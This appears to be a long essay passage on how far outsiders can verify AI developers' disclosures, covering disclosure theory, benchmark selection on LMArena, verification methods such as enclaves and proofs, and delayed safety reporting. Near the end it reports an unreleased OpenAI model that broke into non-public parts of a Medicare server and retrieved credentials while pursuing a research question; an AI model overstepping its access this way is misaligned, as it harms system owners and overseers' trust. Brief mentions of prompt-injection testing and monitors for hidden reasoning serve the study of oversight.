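Suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and that readers can verify any figure the developer publishes, but that publishing costs 10 points' worth of profit. Developers with quality above some cut-off t publish, and those below it stay silent. The silent developers' average quality is then t/2, so readers assume that figure for each of them. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing, which yields t − 10, and silence, which yields t/2, so t is 20. Developers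 above 20 publish, and readers value all the others at 10.

A developer with a quality of 15 therefore stays silent and accepts a valuation of 10, even though it is better than readers think, because publishing would leave it with only 5. The cut-off in this example is always twice the cost, so a cost of 30 would silence everyone below 60, and a cost of 50 would silence everyone. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports Verrecchia's more general result that the cut-off rises with the cost. In later work, Verrecchia also found that the cut-off falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more.

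The theory assumes that the cost of disclosure doesn't depend on what the company has found, which is doubtful for AI. A company that has discovered an unusually effective safeguard may have the most to lose by describing it, since competitors could copy it, and detailed evidence that a model can help people make weapons could be dangerous to publish. A company may therefore leave an unusually important result out of the public document for a reason other than embarrassment.

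Silence is also ambiguous if the company may have nothing to report. Milgrom had suggested modelling a market where buyers cannot verify how much a seller knows, and the accounting scholar Ronald Dye developed such a theory in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free, but one developer in four has not run the test and cannot prove it. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, developers that ran the test will publish only scores above 33. Half of the silent developers have no result, and their average quality is 50. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Readers who cannot tell them apart value them all at 33, so a company that scored 20 gains 13 points by staying silent.

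This may be the most common situation in AI. A developer could run hundreds of tests on a model, so the absence of any particular one proves little. A company could also skip a test it expected to go badly, then truthfully say it had no results. A rule requiring every developer to run a certain test, or at least to state whether it has done so, would make silence much easier to interpret.

### Readers in the laboratory

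Few readers are as rational as these theories assume. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. If unravelling worked, receivers would assume the worst about silence and almost every sender would disclose. Instead, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. For instance, if the secret is a number from 1 to 5, a sender with a 2 benefits from hiding it from a receiver who will guess 3.

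A minority of trusting readers is enough to stop the unravelling. In the example with quality from 0 to 100 and free disclosure, suppose that a quarter of readers treat a silent developer as average, at 50, and that the developer cares about the average of all readers' opinions. Developers with quality below 20 will then stay silent, just as they would if all readers were rational and disclosure cost 10. Readers of system cards also seldom learn what a missing result would have been, so they rarely get the feedback that helped Jin and colleagues' receivers.

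A second line of experiments tested a different kind of disclosure, in which advisers reveal their own conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers randomly divided 147 students into advisers and estimators and asked the estimators to guess the value of the coins in six jars. Advisers examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, after reading one adviser's suggestion.

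The researchers paid all estimators for accuracy. They also paid one group of advisers for accurate estimates, and paid two other groups more for higher estimates. In one of these two groups, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion describing how the adviser was paid. The true average value of the jars was $18.16.

| What advisers earned money for | Told to the estimator? | Average suggestion | Amount above the adviser's own private estimate |
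|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4, so estimators would have had to discount the advice by an extra $4 to be no worse off. The researchers concluded that people generally discount biased advice too little. They suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to mark down the advice, while others may have felt morally free to mislead people who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later examined both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

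Another experiment in Cain's dissertation suggests why warnings help so little. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. Students first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions pulled students' answers strongly toward them, and the warnings made no significant difference.

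The coin-jar advisers had little reason to protect a reputation, because they were anonymous and nobody learned the true values for the first three jars. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later coin-jar experiment by Deck and Tracy, studied advisers who did have reputations to protect. It concluded that compulsory disclosure of conflicts can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The legal scholar Robertson found that a disclosure requirement improved lay people's decisions when they could also consult unbiased advisers.

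In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory results conflict and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. But they argue that experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI researcher who sincerely overrates a model is harder to guard against than one who lies about it deliberately.

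Readers already know that an AI company profits from selling its model, so the closest parallel in AI to disclosing a conflict of interest is probably the caveat. A company that has warned on page 150 that its tests may miss dangerous behaviour might feel freer to write a confident summary on page 1. The coin-jar results make this plausible, but students guessing the value of coins are in a very different position from a safety team with colleagues, lawyers and a public record.

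### Senders who do not know the truth

A more basic difference between AI developers and the senders in these theories is what they know. The apple seller knows how many apples are in the box, but an AI developer often doesn't know how safe its model is and can publish a wrong figure in good faith, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's health scores. This complicates the case for penalties, because penalizing every false statement, including honest mistakes, makes publishing riskier for truthful companies too. Suppose an honest figure has a 5% chance of turning out wrong and the penalty is 40, measured in the same units as quality. The expected penalty for publishing is then 2, and in the example with quality from 0 to 100, every developer with quality below 4 stays silent. Penalizing only dishonesty or carelessness avoids much of this problem.

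Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what good news is. More apples are better for every buyer, but a model that is good at finding flaws in software may please investors and alarm regulators. A company that says nothing about this ability could be hiding weakness from investors or strength from regulators, so readers do not know which way to adjust their beliefs. For the same reason, a company's warning that its own model is dangerous is not always an admission against its interests, because the warning may help to sell the model as powerful.

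Readers also need some idea of what to ask. Grossman thought that buyers who want a few specific facts can ask for them and draw their own conclusions if the seller refuses. A legal duty to disclose seems more useful for something like a house, which could have so many different defects that a buyer would not know where to start. AI models are like houses in this respect. But Grossman also warned that sellers who fear lawsuits under a broad duty will disclose so much, some of it irrelevant, that buyers can no longer judge quality from it. He concluded that no such duty is needed where disclosure costs nothing, and advised "extreme caution" about applying it where disclosure is costly. Readers of a very long system card face both difficulties, because they may not know which tests to look for and may not notice that one is missing.

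## Which claims in a technical report outsiders can check

A claim deserves more weight if someone can check it, and claims within the same technical report differ in this respect. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. It doesn't specify who those people are, and a developer's engineers might quickly settle a claim that nobody outside the company could. The table sorts common claims by the access an outsider would need to check them.

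| Claim | Example | Access needed for a real test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 86.4% on a multiple-choice test | The model and the questions | Whether the model saw the questions in training |
| Refusal rate | 98% of dangerous requests refused | The model, the requests and the grading rules | Whether the model or a filter refused |
| Architecture | Number of parameters | The weights | Very little |
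| Training data | Public and licensed text | The data, and evidence that the developer used it | Whether the published data are complete |
| Compute and cost | $5.6 million | Internal logs and invoices | Which costs ought to count |
| Internal safety test | Half as many warnings as the last model | The test set-up and records of the runs | Whether the test resembles real use |
| Something was not done | No special training for an exam | All the training data and a record of every run | Whether the records are complete |

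Outsiders often need less access to refute a claim than to confirm it. If a model recites an unpublished exam paper word for word, the developer's statement that it never trained on that paper is almost certainly false. But a model that can't recite the paper may still have been trained on it.

### GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes in a few sentences how the company built the model. GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then adjusted it with human feedback. The company cited competition and safety as reasons for giving "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction" or training method, but promised to share more with unnamed third parties. Fourteen months later, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*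 (2024), an entry in the scorecard that Lambert criticised, still listed the size of GPT-4's training data as not disclosed.

The benchmark scores were much easier to test. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and 67.0% on HumanEval, a public set of short programming tasks. OpenAI also stated how many worked examples it had put in each prompt, which can affect the score, so anyone with API access could ask the same questions in much the same way. But OpenAI had run these benchmarks on the base model, before adjusting it with human feedback, and most customers could use only the adjusted version. A gap of a point or two between their scores and OpenAI's could have come from that difference, so only a large gap would have been suspicious.

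An outsider, Eric Martínez, corrected the report's best-known result without testing the model. OpenAI had put GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam at about the 90th percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Martínez compared that score with public exam statistics. The 90th percentile was roughly right for people who took the exam in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July. GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile among July candidates and at about the 62nd among first-time candidates. The reported percentile could therefore mislead most readers even if the score was accurate.

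OpenAI also stated that it had done no specific training for the exams. It acknowledged that a minority of the questions had appeared in the training data, and for each exam it reported the lower of the scores with and without those questions. Readers could not search the data themselves. OpenAI also disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, another collection of tests, had accidentally got into the training set, so it left BIG-bench out of the results. This disclosure is some evidence that the company looked for overlap, but it doesn't show that the company found all of it.

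Outsiders could test for memorisation indirectly by comparing the model's performance on old and new questions, since it cannot have memorised questions written after its training data ended. Within days of the launch, the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and none of ten recent ones. A difference that large is hard to explain without memorisation, although twenty problems is a small sample and the result is not evidence about the bar exam.

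The report's most technical claim was that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Here C is the computing power used in training, and c is the loss that no amount of computing would remove. In the published graph, GPT-4 falls almost exactly on the curve. But readers could not check the computing power, because OpenAI had scaled the axis so that GPT-4's equalled 1, or the data, because OpenAI had measured the loss on its own private code. They also could not check when OpenAI made the prediction, which it said was soon after training began and without looking at partial results.

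Outsiders could check some figures only in part. Human raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. Nobody else had those prompts, but both models were available, so outsiders could have run the same experiment with their own prompts. This would have shown them whether GPT-4 was generally better, which was probably what they wanted to know, but not whether the 70.2% figure was correct.

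### A frontier system card in 2026

OpenAI still discloses little about training. Its card for GPT-6 Astra mentions diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, but the section on training gives no model size, computing power or cost. Because of European law, OpenAI has also published a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the types and quantities of training data and states that the model is not a modified version of an earlier one. The EU's template requires quantities only in broad ranges. Website owners can check a small part of such a summary because their server logs may show whether OpenAI's crawler visited, though a visit doesn't prove that the site's text was used to train the model.

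The bigger change since 2023 is in what the company measures. The GPT-4 report opened with results on public exams, while the Astra card opens with safety results, many of them from tests that only OpenAI can run. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider would need the tasks, the monitor that raised the flags and the records of both models to check this.

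Another figure concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. The share of OpenAI's automated attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. An outsider can attack the model too, but the result depends so heavily on which attacks are used that a rate of 95% wouldn't contradict OpenAI's. The company also tested Astra with Gray Swan, a security firm, which at least gives readers a second source of attacks.

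Many of the card's claims are about what did not happen. OpenAI states that half the prompts in one test came from an attacking program that it had not used to generate training data. It also reports seeing no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an outside commentary, objects that several of the card's claims about what the model cannot do seem unjustified, including on this subject. Only OpenAI's records could confirm that it saw no evidence, because that claim is about its own search. A claim that the model cannot do something is about the model itself, so anyone could refute it with a single counterexample, but no finite number of failed attempts would prove it.

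Restricted access also makes some claims about Anthropic's models difficult to test. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 match or beat the earlier Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card* explains that Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests. An ordinary customer who tried to reproduce the hacking scores on Fable would mostly be testing the classifiers.

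An outsider who repeats a developer's test exactly may still be testing a different system. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, pointed out in *Safety cases we can check together* (August 2026) that no outsider can confirm that the system a developer tested is the one people are using, or that the published transcript is complete. Tang also observed that a model with the same name may be a different model tomorrow. OpenAI likewise warns in its own card that its comparison scores for older models may reflect later versions of them and may differ from the scores published at launch. A reader who notices a difference can't tell whether the model, the test or the grading changed.

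### What open weights settle

Open weights remove much of this uncertainty, because a researcher's own copy of the model doesn't change. The researcher can count its parameters and rerun its benchmarks at any time. Outsiders have to infer the architecture of a closed model, and they only occasionally succeed. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues worked out the internal width of two older OpenAI models through the API for less than $20. OpenAI then changed the API to make this harder.

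Weights alone reveal little about how a developer made them. The critique on EleutherAI's blog cites BLOOM, BigScience's 2022 model, as one designed to put transparency into practice. BigScience published the 176-billion-parameter model's weights, training code and training logs, along with detailed descriptions of the data, which covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It also released part of the data under access controls, and researchers built a tool for searching it, so someone who suspected that BLOOM had memorised a passage could look for the passage there.

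A more recent example is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released in November 2025. The institute published the weights, the code, copies of the model from successive stages of training, and a training set of about six trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Outsiders can test a claim such as "we did not train on this benchmark" by searching the training set, though they can easily miss paraphrased questions. Repeating the training would be a stronger test, but few outsiders could afford it. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and is much less capable than the leading closed models, so outsiders cannot check the models with the most worrying abilities as thoroughly as they can check Olmo 3.

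DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is far more typical of open-weight companies, several of which disclose little else, as Stanford's scorecard has found. It published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 with a detailed technical report, but kept the training data private. The report contains what is probably the most famous cost figure in AI, $5.576 million. The calculation behind it is simple:

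- Training on the main body of text took 2.664 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H800 chips.
- Extending the length of text that the model could handle took 119,000 hours, and later fine-tuning took 5,000.
- DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run of one model. DeepSeek stated beside the figure that it excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also doesn't include salaries or chip purchases. When the company's next model, R1, alarmed investors in January 2025, many people mistook the figure for the cost of R1, or of everything DeepSeek had done to catch up with American companies.

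Outsiders can check whether the number of chip-hours is plausible. The weights show that V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would average about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That efficiency is ordinary, so the claim is believable.

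But outsiders can confirm only one of the three numbers in that calculation from the weights. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens for twice as many hours, the calculated efficiency would be the same, and nobody could tell the difference from the weights. Outsiders would need DeepSeek's logs and invoices to check the tokens and hours, and those records still wouldn't settle whether a fair cost should include the failed experiments.

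Open weights are also useful where a developer has made no safety claims. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, and found published model-specific safety results for 31. Only nine of those had results available by launch. If the weights are public, outsiders can run the missing tests themselves, though they still won't find out what the company knew when it released the model.

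### Checking without publishing everything

Developers of closed models won't usually publish their weights and data so that outsiders can check a claim such as a refusal rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many key details are confidential, and often should be, and that interpreting them takes expert judgement. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations to address this problem, covering institutions, software and hardware. These included outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, audit trails, secure chips and public money for academic computing. They compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust manufacturers because of the surrounding laws, institutions and engineering standards, not because of the manufacturers' publicity.

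Most of these recommendations would require developers to give up staff time and some privacy, while the tenth would cost governments money. Their main limit is that a developer can ignore them. Several of the lead writers worked at OpenAI, and one recommendation was for an AI lab to measure in great detail the computing power used for a single project. Three years later, OpenAI declined to give any figure for the computing power used for GPT-4. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

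#### Hash commitments

The easiest technical method is a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A developer could put 1,000 dangerous requests and the grading rules into a file, publish the hash before testing the model, and show the file to an auditor a year later. If the hash still matches, the developer hasn't replaced the difficult requests with easy ones.

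The developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file contained only a refusal rate, anyone could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

Publishing a hash of a file takes almost no effort. OpenAI reported that it had "registered predictions" of GPT-4's HumanEval score before training finished, and a hash published at the time would have let readers confirm that. But a hash shows only that a file existed and hasn't changed, and the contents may have been false from the start. A company could also publish hashes for twenty tests and later reveal only the one that went well, unless it had to publish all its hashes in one place.

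Companies can keep a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes such a log for the decisions that authorise an AI agent's actions. The paper stresses that customers must be able to verify the log with an independent tool, since otherwise they have to rely on the party whose conduct is in doubt. It also warns that completeness is easy to get wrong, so software that cannot determine whether an exported log is complete should mark it as incomplete.

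Tang would apply the same idea to models by publishing a hash of each version in use as part of its name. Someone with the weights could then replay a question and see whether the answer matched. This requires the model to give the same answer every time, which large services often don't guarantee. Rounding errors can depend on which other requests the chips are processing, and eliminating this variation tends to slow the service down.

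#### Test code and Evaluation Cards

Developers can also publish the code for their tests. With GPT-4, OpenAI released Evals, a framework for running benchmarks and inspecting the results one by one. Publishing code takes little effort, but publishing the questions with it can ruin the test, because they may end up in the next model's training data. Code alone may also be insufficient to reproduce a run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. Of these, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

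*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects published scores and traces each one to the exact test behind it. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported. The cards also flag missing settings, show who reported each score and point out where organisations disagree.

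The researchers applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the degree of randomness. Where a developer and an outside tester both reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

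The cards take developers very little work, since the software gathers most of the information automatically. They make it obvious when a score has only one source, but they can't show whether that source is right, because a developer could invent a score and still fill in every setting.

#### Secure environments

Private tests create a problem for both sides. If outsiders send their questions through an API, the developer can see them and might train on them, even by accident. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some testers of Claude Fable 5 withheld their private questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Developers, meanwhile, don't want to hand over their weights for outsiders to test.

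Google DeepMind (2026) announced a way around this on August 27, which it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also contains a secret key from the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the software it is running. The test then has four steps:

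1. One party rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both parties ask for the signed hash and compare it with the software they expected.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. Each reviews the other's code, which may have some parts blacked out. A program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
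4. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they agreed should have it.

In the pilot, the auditing institute AVERI, where Brundage now works, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. No model had processed these questions before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a Singaporean context. An earlier trial in 2024 had used GPT-2, which was long outdated by then, and a sample of five questions.

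Trask and colleagues reported that the extra computing was under 5%. Negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code was a larger burden for the parties. The pilot ran on a single chip, but the biggest models would need many enclaves working together.

The researchers acknowledge that it also fell short of the design. Google's model relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all the code. Nobody outside could rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, so the evaluator relied on Google for part of its protection against Google. Even in the full design, both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not to conspire against them.

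An enclave can show which model produced particular answers, but not that customers get the same model, which was Tang's objection. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that addresses this by letting users verify that they are interacting with a model that passed the audit. To offer this guarantee to everyone, a developer would also have to run its public service in enclaves, a much bigger commitment than running one test.

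Tang's proposal combines several of these methods. The developer would run the tests for its system card in an enclave that records every transcript, and deposit a copy of the model with a third party. It would commit in advance to releasing that copy under stated conditions, for example once public models were more capable in every dangerous area. Outsiders could then check the old transcripts against the model itself, but only long after the people who relied on the card had made their decisions.

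#### Cryptographic proofs

Tang suggests zero-knowledge proofs for the period before release. These let a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights. For each answer, it produces a small file showing that the committed weights lead to that answer when given the question. Anyone can check the file without learning the weights.

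Producing the proofs is slow. The zkLLM system, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a test of 1,000 requests would take about ten days if the proofs ran one after another, and today's leading models are much larger. A proof also covers only the arithmetic, not whether the requests were difficult, the grader was fair or the developer published every run.

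Proofs about training usually rely on spot checks. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data used between copies. An auditor can then repeat the training for some of the intervals and check whether each result matches the next saved copy. If there are 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 1% of them, an auditor who repeats 300 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified interval, for 3% of the original computing cost. For DeepSeek V3's main training run, that would be about $160,000.

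The auditor would need to see the data, at least for the chosen intervals. Because of rounding errors, the repeated training never matches the original exactly, and a dishonest developer might exploit whatever margin the auditor allows. Spot checks also can't reveal a run that the developer left out of its records. So they could support a claim that DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU hours on this run, but not a claim that it used none on others.

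### Results that need no trust in the developer

AI companies have published mathematical claims that outsiders can fully verify, while revealing almost nothing about their models. Ding and colleagues call formal theorem proving the purest case of built-in verification. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it, and the result is the same whoever runs it.

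In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anyone could download the Lean proof and check it on their own computer without knowing the size of OpenAI's model, how it was trained or how many attempts had failed.

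A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement claims, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Checking a proof also doesn't show how it was found. In its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic stated that an internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Anyone can check the mathematics, but "no human input" is a claim that something was not done, which only Anthropic's records could confirm. Nor does the checker test whether a proof properly credits earlier work. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's machine-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but complained that the company had not properly credited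 the human work it built on.

Proof checkers can't yet verify safety claims, because they need an exact statement to check. Mathematicians had agreed for decades on what the Exponential Time Hypothesis meant, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a dangerous request or an acceptable answer. People therefore have to judge what counts as either before a computer can check a refusal rate.

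## Omission, timing and selective reporting

A company can mislead readers without publishing a false sentence, as the selective developer did by leaving out its Swahili results. Real companies have given readers a wrong or incomplete picture by choosing which result to publish, by publishing late and by publishing nothing. It is often hard to tell how much of this they intended.

### A score for a different model

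Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weights model, in April 2025. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Meta praised Maverick's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people type a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The scores work like chess ratings, so a model should win about 64% of the votes against one rated 100 points lower. The experimental version's score put it in second place.

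The model that people could download differed from the experimental version that had scored 1417. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers noticed the difference, and Meta replied "somewhat evasively" that it experimented with all sorts of versions and that the experimental one was optimised for chat. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, which showed the experimental version giving long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena also added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

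Meta's sentence was true, the company had called the model an experimental chat version, and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But someone reading about a free download would naturally assume the score was for that download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena updated its rules as a result. In the September 2025 version of its policy (LMArena, 2025), it limits the leaderboard to generally available models and promises a public log of changes to the method.

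### The versions that nobody saw

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a kind of selection that was even harder for readers to notice. The paper analysed data on about 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that LMArena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before the release of Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, and academic labs tested none.

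Choosing the best score from several versions of a model exaggerates its quality even if the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. Researchers entered two identical copies of one model on a leaderboard, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

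In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, about 20 points either way. This is correct, but a developer that can choose between scores benefits from that error. If we treat 20 points as a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The margin shrinks as votes accumulate, and LMArena's own estimate of the bias is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes come in after release, but by then the developer has already used the score in its launch announcement. LMArena conceded some of this by planning to mark the scores of models whose developers had tested more than ten versions in parallel as "provisional" until those models had 2,000 fresh votes.

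LMArena has a better case against the study's largest number. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of testing many versions, and they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. These can't both be right for the same simulation. LMArena points out that the gain depends on how much the versions are assumed to vary, and that the researchers chose this figure arbitrarily. The researchers also never saw the private scores of Meta's 27 versions, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta gained.

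The two sides also disagree about whether the testing was secret. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as it has capacity for. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing one did not. LMArena also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the leaderboard. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, and they disclosed this interest.

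Private testing also gives developers more of the questions that voters ask. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. Still, a reader who sees only the final score can't tell how much Arena data the model was trained on.

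When the versions really differ, LMArena considers selection good because it helps developers find their best model. That defence is fair if the public gets the winning version, but with Llama 4 it did not. Even when the public does get the winner, readers need to know how many versions competed, just as Milgrom's buyer needed to know how many tests the salesman had run. A phrase such as "the best of 27 versions we tried" would be enough. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules that would ban developers from withdrawing scores and limit them to testing perhaps three versions at a time.

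### Results that arrive late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety results several weeks later. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that Google had promised the Biden White House it would publish reports for all significant new public releases. The promise didn't clearly require Google to release the report with the model, so Google may have kept its promise.

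Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. It published a short model card in April and the detailed report in June, when the model became generally available, so anyone deciding in March whether to build on Gemini 2.5 Pro had to do so without the results. Calling a model experimental is a useful warning that it may change or break, but it doesn't reduce what people already using the model can do with it.

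OpenAI's delay in 2026 affected an organisation that could have acted on the information. In June, one of OpenAI's unreleased models gained access to non-public parts of a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given the model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble answering it, it found a way to run commands on the server.

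Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament, to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

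Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts the delay from the day of the breach. For about 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its model had done, which is a failure of monitoring. The disclosure delay was the remaining 29 days. OpenAI attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a parliamentary inquiry the same reason in October. Kwon added that the company had since learned it was better to inform people even with partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

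OpenAI still got the facts wrong after four weeks of checking, though wanting to get them right is a respectable reason for a short delay. Its email said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. But its apology dated September 28, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things that the model retrieved, according to the passages reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An agency that believes nobody has taken its passwords has less reason to change them, so the error could have mattered more than the delay.

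### No document at all

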